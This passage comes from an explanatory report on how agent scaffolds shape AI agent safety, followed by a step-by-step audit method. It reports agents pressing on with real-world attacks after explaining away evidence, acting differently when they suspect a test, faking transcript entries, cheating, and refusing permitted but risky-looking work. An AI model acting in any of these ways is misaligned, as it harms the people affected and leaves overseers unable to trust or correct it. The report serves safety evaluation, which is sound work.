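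False explicit statements can also do harm. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts wrongly described the models as offline, which probably made it easier for them to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. The false statement can't be the only cause, because Mythos 5 kept attacking in AISI's replays even when the edited summary stated that it was on the real internet. The task in both exercises was also difficult, which gave the model an incentive to interpret the evidence in a way that let it continue.

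Giving the internal research model permission to end its task had a large effect on its behavior. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the run, and the model had gone looking for another. Anthropic replayed the run with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replay began later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

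In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result can't show how they would act if they believed the target was real.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. The same fake-looking company name could lead a model to attack because it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, or to hold back because it suspects a test of its conduct. Developers therefore can't assume that making a workspace look more or less like a test will make an agent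 safer.

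## What comparisons of whole scaffolds can and cannot show

Anyone who uses an agent gets its tool definitions, error messages, memory and workspace together. To measure their combined effect, researchers keep the model and tasks the same, replace the whole scaffold, and record how often the agent succeeds or behaves safely. They may compare two scaffolds, or one scaffold with the bare model, which receives a prompt and writes a single reply.

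Most safety tests use the bare model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, use "scaffold-generalization" to mean the assumption that a model's answers to such tests predict how an agent built on it will act. They doubt this assumption because an agent reads long streams of mixed material instead of a short description, can act instead of picking a listed answer, interacts with its surroundings, and reasons in steps that the scaffold organizes. They consider the question open until experiments settle it.

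### Six models, with and without scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and tool use for up to five rounds. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search tool that covered only the prompt. In the second, another copy of the model criticized the first copy's answer, looking for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy could then revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model split a question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call.

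The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. The fourth measures sycophancy and counts an answer as safe if the model doesn't simply adopt the user's opinion. The table shows the share of safe answers across all four, and how many percentage points each scaffold added or removed.

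| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Across all 60,112 answers, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

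The effect varied widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, but raised them by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench. Even that gain was mixed, because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests while Llama 4 refused fewer unsafe ones (83.2% instead of 94.4%).

On sycophancy, the average change with map-reduce was only 0.4 points, although on the same questions Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can have large effects in opposite directions and still explain that little of the variation.

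### Separating the answer format from the scaffold

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but under map-reduce the model did most of its work on open-ended questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original prompts, but in only 8 of the 423 requests that carried the smaller questions. Only the final call included the options again.

To measure the effect of format by itself, Gringras wrote 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Five models answered each version directly and through a scaffold that gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, for control questions, correct.

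| | Direct | Three workers and a final call |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Open-ended | 76.6% | 76.1% |

The scaffold made almost no difference in either format. Open-ended answers scored higher than multiple-choice answers by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, and lower by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the difference in scoring.

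This scaffold isn't the one that lowered safety, because its workers saw the whole question. Gringras therefore ran the original map-reduce again on 200 questions, this time adding the answer options to every worker's prompt. The share of the loss that this recovered is

recovered share = (options restored − map-reduce) / (direct − map-reduce)

Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce once the options were restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 91%, of the loss. The figure was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The added text also told the workers to consider the options, so the wording could have contributed. Still, much of the drop in four of the five models seems to come from the workers missing part of the question, which is a loss of information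 about the task rather than an effect of an instruction or a hint.

### The same calls with different instructions

Another of Gringras's experiments kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions in the prompts. Instructions to review aggressively for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ in all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, replying that the answer was unknown on 31.6% of the questions where the passage gave it, up from 9.4% with a direct call. Instructions to review aggressively for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by up to 18.7 points.

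With minimal instructions, the same four calls changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, and Gringras concludes that the effect comes from the wording, not the length of the chain. This conclusion fits the BBQ results better than the TruthfulQA results, where the chain with minimal instructions raised Llama 4's score from 69.0% to 79.3%. Gringras reports no significance tests for these results.

These results are about models' answers and provide very little evidence about what agents do. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool, and none of the tools could harm anyone. The small effect of ReAct therefore doesn't conflict with the drop in refusals that Rodríguez and colleagues found when models had the tools for a harmful task. Gringras also built the test software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding that model reduces the loss from map-reduce to 5.6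 points.

### Harmful requests to scientific agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared bare models with working products. They sent four GPT models, and five scientific agents running on each, 50 undisguised requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful. Every system answered each request three times, and a request counted as a success for the user if at least one answer was harmful (pass@3). The first row of the table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded with each bare model, and the other rows give the change from that figure in percentage points.

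| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With DrugAgent, a model that had almost never helped gave at least one harmful answer to 72% of the requests. With STELLA, the same model still almost never helped. No scaffold raised the share of requests that GPT-6 Luna answered harmfully at least once.

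Each of the 50 requests accounts for 2 percentage points, so the decreases in the table are too small to count as improvements. Pass@3 can also rise when the number of harmful answers doesn't. With GPT-5.2, 2 of the 150 answers were harmful both with and without CACTUS, but pass@3 rose from 2% to 4% with CACTUS because the harmful answers came from two requests instead of one. DrugAgent had a large effect on that model by either measure, raising the average share of harmful answers from 1.3% to 50.0%.

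An agent can give few harmful answers without refusing often. GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the requests on its own and only 8.7% inside DrugAgent, yet the average share of harmful answers fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Many of the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been incomplete or chemically useless. If so, a more capable model in the same scaffold could do more harm even if it refused just as often.

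General scientific ability doesn't explain the pattern. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 28% in DrugAgent and 76% in STELLA. DrugAgent also produced the most harmful answers, while STELLA left the model's safety unchanged. Lee and colleagues write that they don't know which parts of the scaffolds are responsible, but list instructions, added context, repeated calls, tools and the control code as candidates.

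### Coding scaffolds and the missing rerun

When a coding agent scores higher with one scaffold than with another, part of the gap may be chance, because an agent rarely repeats its own results exactly. Developers often credit the scaffold with higher scores, and single comparisons seem to support them. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites one benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

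In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed to measure how much results vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

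Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) of prompt and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. On a larger set of 445 tasks, their average pass rates over four models were 0.2 points apart. The extra text evidently made little difference to whether the agents fixed bugs. It could still have changed whether they asked before deleting a file, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

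Liu and Han found scaffold effects in particular pairings of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode didn't, which probably explains OpenCode's deficit with Qwen. Replies reached that limit in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed.

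A single run of such a comparison can also easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first pass through the larger set. On the second pass, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Anyone who had run only the second pass would have reported that gap as an effect of the scaffold.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found a small scaffold effect. Across three models in three scaffolds, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But a scaffold can matter a great deal when resources are limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and compared two configurations of one scaffold. The configuration that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent was stuck solved 72 of 169 tasks, while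 the other solved 43.

Scaffolds also change from week to week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on 50 tasks, attempting each task twice. The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend, while average token use per task grew from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

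Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the variation in success rates to the releases, because 87.7% of the tasks ended the same way in both runs. But a rough calculation from the other 12.3% suggests that the success rates of 35 identical releases would still span about 10 points by chance, compared with the 16 observed.

The rise in token use is much clearer. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor from the day before but did not fix more bugs. It included rewritten search tools and a change to how tool results appear to the model, and it passed all of the project's automated tests.

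### Why the cause stays hidden

A scaffold's names, descriptions or structure may have influenced the agent in each of these comparisons, but the comparisons can't measure how much, because too much else changes with them. The critic in Gringras's study is explicitly told to look for bias and sycophancy, so its small benefit on sycophancy may come from those instructions. Map-reduce adds calls, but it also removes answer options. OpenCode's trouble with Qwen apparently came from a length limit, which isn't guidance of any kind.

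A small total effect doesn't show that the parts are harmless either. Suppose a developer replaces a scaffold that includes `send_email`, changing both the system prompt and the tool's description. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which the agent sends an email without asking the user.

| Case | Neither changed | Prompt only | Description only | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
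| A | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% |

In case A, the new prompt contains "Ask before contacting anyone", and the new description presents email as the fastest way to reach a colleague. Each changes the agent's behavior by 20 points, in opposite directions. A comparison of the old scaffold with the new one covers only the first and last columns, so it shows no difference.

In case B, the new prompt says "Ask before any irreversible action", and the new description says that a sent message can't be recalled. The two changes only work together, because the agent needs the rule to know that it should ask and the description to know that the rule applies to email. Comparing the whole scaffolds shows a drop of 35 points but not what each change contributed. Testing each change alone on the old scaffold would be worse, because it would suggest that both are useless.

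The interaction between two changes measures how far the effect of one depends on the other:

interaction = (both − prompt only) − (description only − neither)

In case A the interaction is (40 − 20) − (60 − 40) = 0, so the two effects add up. In case B it is (5 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −35. Calculating it requires all four columns. Gemini 3.5 Flash's results in Gomez's experiment on cheating resembled case B. The reporting tool and the written policy each increased cheating when used alone, and reduced it only when used together.

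Testing every combination soon requires many versions, because each added element doubles the number. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests every combination of five components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review), which takes 2⁵ = 32 versions. Even this test can't separate the effect of being able to call functions from the effect of their descriptions, because "tools" covers both. Making the scaffolds more alike requires fewer versions. Two of the three scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) have exactly the same tools, so a difference between their results can't come from the tool list, though it could come from their prompts or stages, which still differ.

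### Testing the product instead of the model

Someone deciding whether to release or buy an agent needs to know the total effect, whatever its cause. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) separates this purpose from comparing models, where every model should have the same or an equivalent scaffold. A company that wants to know whether its chemistry agent gives harmful answers should test the agent with the scaffold it will ship.

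Comparisons of whole scaffolds show that a model's safety can depend on the scaffold it runs in. GPT-5.2 looks safe on Lee and colleagues' direct requests, but a company that relied on that result when it released DrugAgent would have been badly wrong. *HarnessRisk* (2026) finds the same problem in general-purpose agents. The same model was more than four times less safe in one scaffold than in another. The safest model was GLM-5.2 in one scaffold and MiniMax M3 in two others, so a single ranking of bare models couldn't have predicted the safest model in all three.

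Choosing the scaffold well could matter more for a strong model than for a weak one. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that weaker models often did harm in every scaffold, while stronger ones more often did harm in one scaffold but not in another on the same task.

A test of the product also goes out of date when the product changes. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control code change. That is demanding in practice. Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week during the period Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, and many coding agents update themselves without asking the user.

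## How to audit a scaffold for unintended guidance

An audit starts from the text because comparing whole scaffolds can show that an agent's behavior changed, but not which text changed it. The developer reads everything the model receives, writes down what each item might lead the model to do, and runs experiments on the doubtful items. The example here is an office assistant with `send_email` and a chat tool, whose developer wants it to ask the user before sending any email.

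None of the studies described here tests such an audit from start to finish. The table shows how much support each step has.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Capture the full context at several points in a run | Engineering practice |
| 2. List every item and the rule a reader might infer from it | Inference: experiments show that such items can matter, but not that a reader can predict which ones do |
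| 3. Compare two versions that differ in one doubtful item | Many experiments, using standard statistics |
| 4. Count attempts and needless stopping as well as harm | Experiments in which these measures disagreed |
| 5. Choose a remedy and test it in the same way | Experiments on single remedies, few of which compare them |
| 6. Repeat the audit for each new model | Experiments and company reports in which effects differed by model |

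### Capture what the model receives

The developer should save the requests that the scaffold sends, because the templates don't show what the software adds or cuts. The context changes during a run, so the developer should save requests from several points, such as the first step, the step after a tool error, the step after the scaffold summarizes old messages, and the moment a user returns to an old session.

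In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users noticed forgetfulness and odd tool choices. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. An unrelated display change had hidden the bug in most of the command-line sessions that staff tried, so the developer should capture requests from the same version that users have.

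The saved requests also show whether tool annotations reach the model. If the provider turns tool definitions into a prompt on its own servers, the developer sees only the structured definitions and needs the provider's documentation to learn how the prompt presents them.

Each capture needs a version number or date, because an outside company can change a tool after the developer has reviewed it. Gertler and colleagues propose recording the configuration at the start and end of a run, along with any material change in between. They want software to write these records where the agent can't edit them. They cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI, which found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones executed. For the office assistant, the mail server's log would be a good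 check on the agent's transcript.

### Write down the rule each item implies

The developer next lists every name, description, default value, error text, file and label in the captured context, along with the order of the tools. Beside each item, the developer writes the rule that a new employee might infer from it, then compares that rule with the intended policy. Someone who didn't write the scaffold will probably do this better, because the author already knows what each item was supposed to mean.

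Part of the list for the office assistant might look like this:

| Item | Rule a reader might infer | Intended policy | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: "The fastest way to tell a colleague that work is finished" | Email people when a task is done | Ask before any email | Test |
| `confirmed` parameter, with `true` as the default | The user has usually agreed already | Only the user can confirm | Remove, and have software record the confirmation |
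| Error: "Address blocked. Try another address." | Find a way around the block | Stop and tell the user | Rewrite |
| Saved note: "Emailed the team a summary on Friday" | Send a summary every Friday | Send one only on request | Test |
| Folder name: `ready_to_send` | Somebody has approved these drafts | Drafts still need approval | Rename |
| `send_email` listed before the chat tool | Email is the normal choice | No preference | Balance the order in every test |

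Some of these items can be fixed without an experiment. For example, an error message that suggests a way around a block contradicts the policy and is easy to rewrite. Testing makes more sense when the inferred rule is uncertain or when removing the text would lose something useful.

The list should include resources that no instruction mentions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a computing environment containing several specialist science models, each with a short README file. On a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions, the language models alone answered 96.7% correctly, while the astronomy specialist answered 67.1% correctly. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, including almost all those in which the prompt didn't mention it, and averaged only 68.5%. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better or that someone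 had put it there for them to use. A list of only prompts and tool definitions would have left out the specialist.

Missing information can also guide an agent. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stock-price tool whose description offered a choice between a preset period and start and end dates, but listed only the period as a parameter. In the paper's illustrative case, an agent that needs prices from around last March requests several years of data because a broad period is the only option it can see clearly.

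### Look at behavior as well as text

Reading the scaffold's text won't reveal every problem. For example, Claude used to add "2025" to its web searches. Anthropic fixed this by changing the search tool's description, but the habit may have come from Claude's training. An auditor would have been more likely to notice it in the queries than in the description.

Anthropic describes a loop for finding such problems:

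1. Write realistic tasks based on real uses, each with an outcome that software or another model can check.
2. Run the agent on each task with the tools under test.
3. Record the success rate, running time, number of tool calls, tokens used and tool errors.
4. Read the transcripts, including the raw calls and results, because an agent's own explanation can leave out what matters.
5. Revise the tools, often with Claude's help, and check the revision on tasks that played no part in the tuning.

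Anthropic considers "Schedule a meeting with jane@acme.corp next week" a weak task. A stronger version asks the agent to schedule a meeting with Jane about a particular project, attach the notes from the last planning meeting and reserve a room. The agent then has to look things up and make choices, so tool names and descriptions have more chances to influence it.

The loop is mainly meant to improve performance, so an audit also needs to measure unwanted actions. If a new description makes the office assistant send emails sooner, its success rate and speed could both improve while it asks for permission less often.

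### Change one item at a time

To test a doubtful item, the developer runs the same tasks with two versions of the scaffold that differ only in that item. Hasan and colleagues built client-side software that makes this easier for MCP tools. It supplies either the original description or an alternative, so a developer can switch between them without changing the server.

Suppose the current description is "Sends an email to one recipient." The new version adds "The fastest way to tell a colleague that work is finished." The added sentence also makes the description longer, and length alone could have an effect. A third version should therefore add an equally long sentence unrelated to when to send an email, such as one about which characters an address may contain. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) uses a stricter version of this control, replacing a paragraph of instructions with irrelevant symbols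 and checking that the full prompt has exactly the same number of tokens. It also tests instructions written for a different kind of task, which helps to separate the effect of relevant guidance from the effect of having any guidance.

The developer must balance the order of the tools. If `send_email` came first more often in the new version, the effect of its position could be mistaken for an effect of the description, since position alone shifted choices by about 72 percentage points in an earlier experiment. In a test with 200 tasks, the developer should list `send_email` first in 100 and second in the other 100, and keep each task's order the same in both versions. The developer should also check the results for each order as well as their average.

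The developer should also compare the current scaffold with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If identical versions seem to differ more often than chance would explain, the audit's comparison method is faulty.

AI auditors can run some of these tests, but their results can depend on the resources they receive. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds this by giving automated auditors of coding agents different resources, such as access to a codebase. An auditor should therefore have the same prompt and tools when it tests each version of a scaffold.

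### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the office assistant sends emails without asking in 10% of tasks with the current description, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. With one run per task and no allowance for using the same tasks in both versions, it becomes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

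Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. z₁ is 1.96, which sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. z₂ is 0.84, which gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The square of their sum is 7.85, so:

n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 196

The developer therefore needs about 200 independent tasks per version. If the agent sends without asking in 20 tasks with the old description and 40 with the new one, the estimated rise is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. With 50 tasks per version and the same rates, the interval would run from −4 to 24, which is compatible with no effect.

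Smaller effects take many more tasks to detect. A rise from 10% to 15%, for example, takes about 680 tasks per version. Rare actions are even harder to measure, because if the agent never sends anything without asking in 200 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce the number needed, because the agent is more likely to send without asking in some tasks than in others, whatever the description. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, the agent sends without asking in 8 with both versions, in 2 only with the old one and in 12 only with the new one. The rates are still 10% and 20%, but comparing the versions task by task reduces the variance in the formula from 0.25 to 0.13, so about 100 tasks are enough. The developer usually won't know the overlap in advance, so 200 is a sensible plan.

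Testing 20 harmless items at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average. Developers should retest any flagged item on new tasks before treating the effect as established.

### Why repeated runs don't count as new tasks

Running 20 tasks ten times each gives much less information than running 200 different tasks once each, though both produce 200 results. In an extreme case, the agent always sends without asking in 2 of the 20 tasks and never does in the other 18. The measured rate is 10%, but nine of the ten runs of each task add no information. A different set of 20 tasks might include none where the agent sends without asking, or five, which would change the rate to 0% or 25%.

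*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the two sources of variation. For *n* tasks with *T* runs each, the variance of the average is:

variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

σ_b² is the variance between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. If each source accounts for half of the total variance, ten runs of each of 20 tasks are worth about as much as single runs of 36 independent tasks.

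Lightly edited copies of a task have the same problem. Forty situations with five wordings each are closer to 40 tasks than to 200, so the analysis should treat each situation as one unit. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a result look more than three times as precise as it is. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation.

Repeated runs are still useful because agents are inconsistent. Wiedmann and colleagues ran 432 configurations of an agent five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of the configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. They conclude that a reliable comparison takes about five runs of each configuration. That advice concerns performance on a particular task, whereas an audit should find out how the agent behaves on tasks it hasn't seen. When good tasks are scarce, running each one several times will help, but the developer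 should average the results for each task before comparing the versions.

### Count attempts and needless stopping

A single success rate would miss much of what the audit is meant to detect, so for each task the developer should record whether the agent tried to send an email without permission, whether an email went out, whether the agent asked for permission it already had, and whether it finished the work. The record should include attempts even when software blocks every forbidden email.

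Software can check most of this from logs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures actions outside the scope of harmless tasks. It identifies them from the state of files before and after a run, an event log and program exit codes, rather than using an AI judge. It also reports task completion, so an agent can't get a good result by doing nothing.

To tell caution from good judgment, the tasks must include some that look risky but are allowed. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, a September 2026 study, built families of four tasks that share the same tools and a similar workflow. In the office assistant's case, a family could look like this:

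| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Send Dana the meeting notes that the user has approved | Send the usual Friday summary to a list that, according to the address book, now includes a competitor |
| **Looks risky** | Send salary data to an outside accountant, with the approval on file | Send a colleague a threatening message |

The agent often has to look something up before it can tell which case applies. A good agent should send the salary data and hold back the Friday summary, although the wording of the requests suggests the opposite.

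Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of models and scaffolds on 1,000 such families, using simulated tools. The table shows five of them.

| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

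A test with only forbidden tasks would make GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 look the same, although Kimi K3 completed twice as much of the permitted work that looked risky. With the same model, the two scaffolds also differed by 8.5 points on that work. Yang and colleagues attribute this to OpenClaw's instructions to keep using tools until the task is complete, but they compared whole scaffolds, so other differences could have contributed.

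Agents can leave a task unfinished because the work is hard as well as because they refuse needlessly. The matched routine task helps distinguish the two. An agent that can send Dana her notes but won't send the accountant an approved file is probably reacting to the apparent risk. Yang and colleagues count forbidden actions as unsafe whether the agent proposes them or carries them out, but their safety judge scores the tool calls that the agent executed. A developer who blocks calls in software should count the proposals separately.

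The audit should cover every model the product may use. Earlier experiments found that the same server name or warning could help with one model and have no effect or do harm with another.

### What it costs to fix descriptions

Any fix to a description also needs testing. Hasan and colleagues had three models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers on six components, including purpose, usage guidelines, limitations and examples. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and an unclear purpose in 56%. The standard was demanding. One `read_mail` tool's description, "Retrieves the content of a specific email", scored low because it was short, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone. The count therefore measures incomplete documentation more than unintended guidance.

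They then used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the descriptions for a benchmark with 231 tasks, and compared four models' results:

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

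The median gain in success was 5.85 points, while the median number of steps rose by 67%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

The increase in steps is less certain than it looks. For the first three models, the figures for the original descriptions come from an earlier study, which used a different web search tool. Hasan and colleagues ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next, which took fewer steps with the rewritten descriptions. But that model also received shorter rewrites than the others, so its result doesn't show whether full rewrites cause extra work.

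Longer descriptions weren't always better. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrite and 67.5% with only the purpose and usage guidelines. On navigation tasks, it did best with the full rewrite. The automated rewriting also left problems. One stock-price description listed "this contradiction requires disambiguation" as a limitation, so an agent reading it would learn that something is wrong but not what to do. A developer who has a model rewrite descriptions should go back to the list of inferred rules and audit the new text too.

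### Choosing a remedy

There are four main ways to remove unintended guidance or limit its effect.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Praise, loaded names and misleading labels | May remove useful information |
| An explicit rule | A policy that covers several tools | The agent may not follow it, and it may have side effects |
| Rewritten or filtered messages | Error texts and other text from outside companies | The filter may misread a message |
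| A limit enforced in code | Actions that must never happen without permission | May block permitted work, and attempts can continue |

Neutral wording is a good place to start, because it removes the cause. For the office assistant, the developer would delete the sentence that says email is the fastest way to report finished work. This works less well if the problem comes from a habit of the model, as it may have with "2025". In that case, the developer needs to add information to the description.

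An explicit rule such as "Ask before sending any email" makes the policy clear even when other text suggests otherwise. In the earlier replays of a security incident, prohibiting an attack worked far better than adding facts that implied it was wrong. But instructions barely change some kinds of behavior. Wiedmann and colleagues used increasingly firm prompts to ask agents to check their answers. Even the firmest, which told agents not to submit an answer unless their own check was convincing, raised the share of runs with a check against reference data only from 19% to 22%. Giving agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled that share, although calls to the tool itself account for some of the increase. A tool for requesting the user's approval might likewise work better than another instruction to ask, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

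Rules can also affect behavior they weren't meant to change. In April 2026, Anthropic added a rule to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each performed 3% worse with the rule. Anthropic withdrew the rule four days after releasing it.

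Filtering suits messages that the developer didn't write. In the experiment on expired logins, deleting an unsuitable terminal command from the error text brought recovery back to the level seen when the message gave only the cause. The filter should still let refusals through, because otherwise the agent may mistake a lack of permission for a fault.

If an action must never happen without permission, only a limit in code is dependable. For example, the scaffold can hold every `send_email` call until the user approves it. Anthropic similarly keeps passwords and access tokens out of reach of the environment where Claude's code runs. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that giving Claude a token with few permissions would still rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with it.

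Enforced limits can still be too broad. Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, which writes a program to check an agent's actions against safety requirements:

| Model | Permitted tasks completed, without and with GuardAgent | Forbidden tasks handled safely, without and with GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% → 18.2% | 99.5% → 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% → 36.4% | 91.2% → 98.9% |
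| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% → 26.0% | 87.2% → 94.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% → 26.8% | 83.5% → 91.9% |

The "permitted" column covers tasks that look risky. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to become safer, and the guard reduced its completed work by over a third. The guard was more useful for Gemini, which became safer with almost no loss of completed work. A simple rule such as waiting for approval should produce fewer mistakes than a program that has to judge whether an action is harmful, though it will interrupt users more often.

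For the office assistant, the developer could combine these remedies by deleting the sentence about speed, stating the policy once in the system prompt and enforcing approval in the scaffold. The developer should then test each change the same way as the original problem, including on tasks where sending is correct.

### Why a new model needs a new audit

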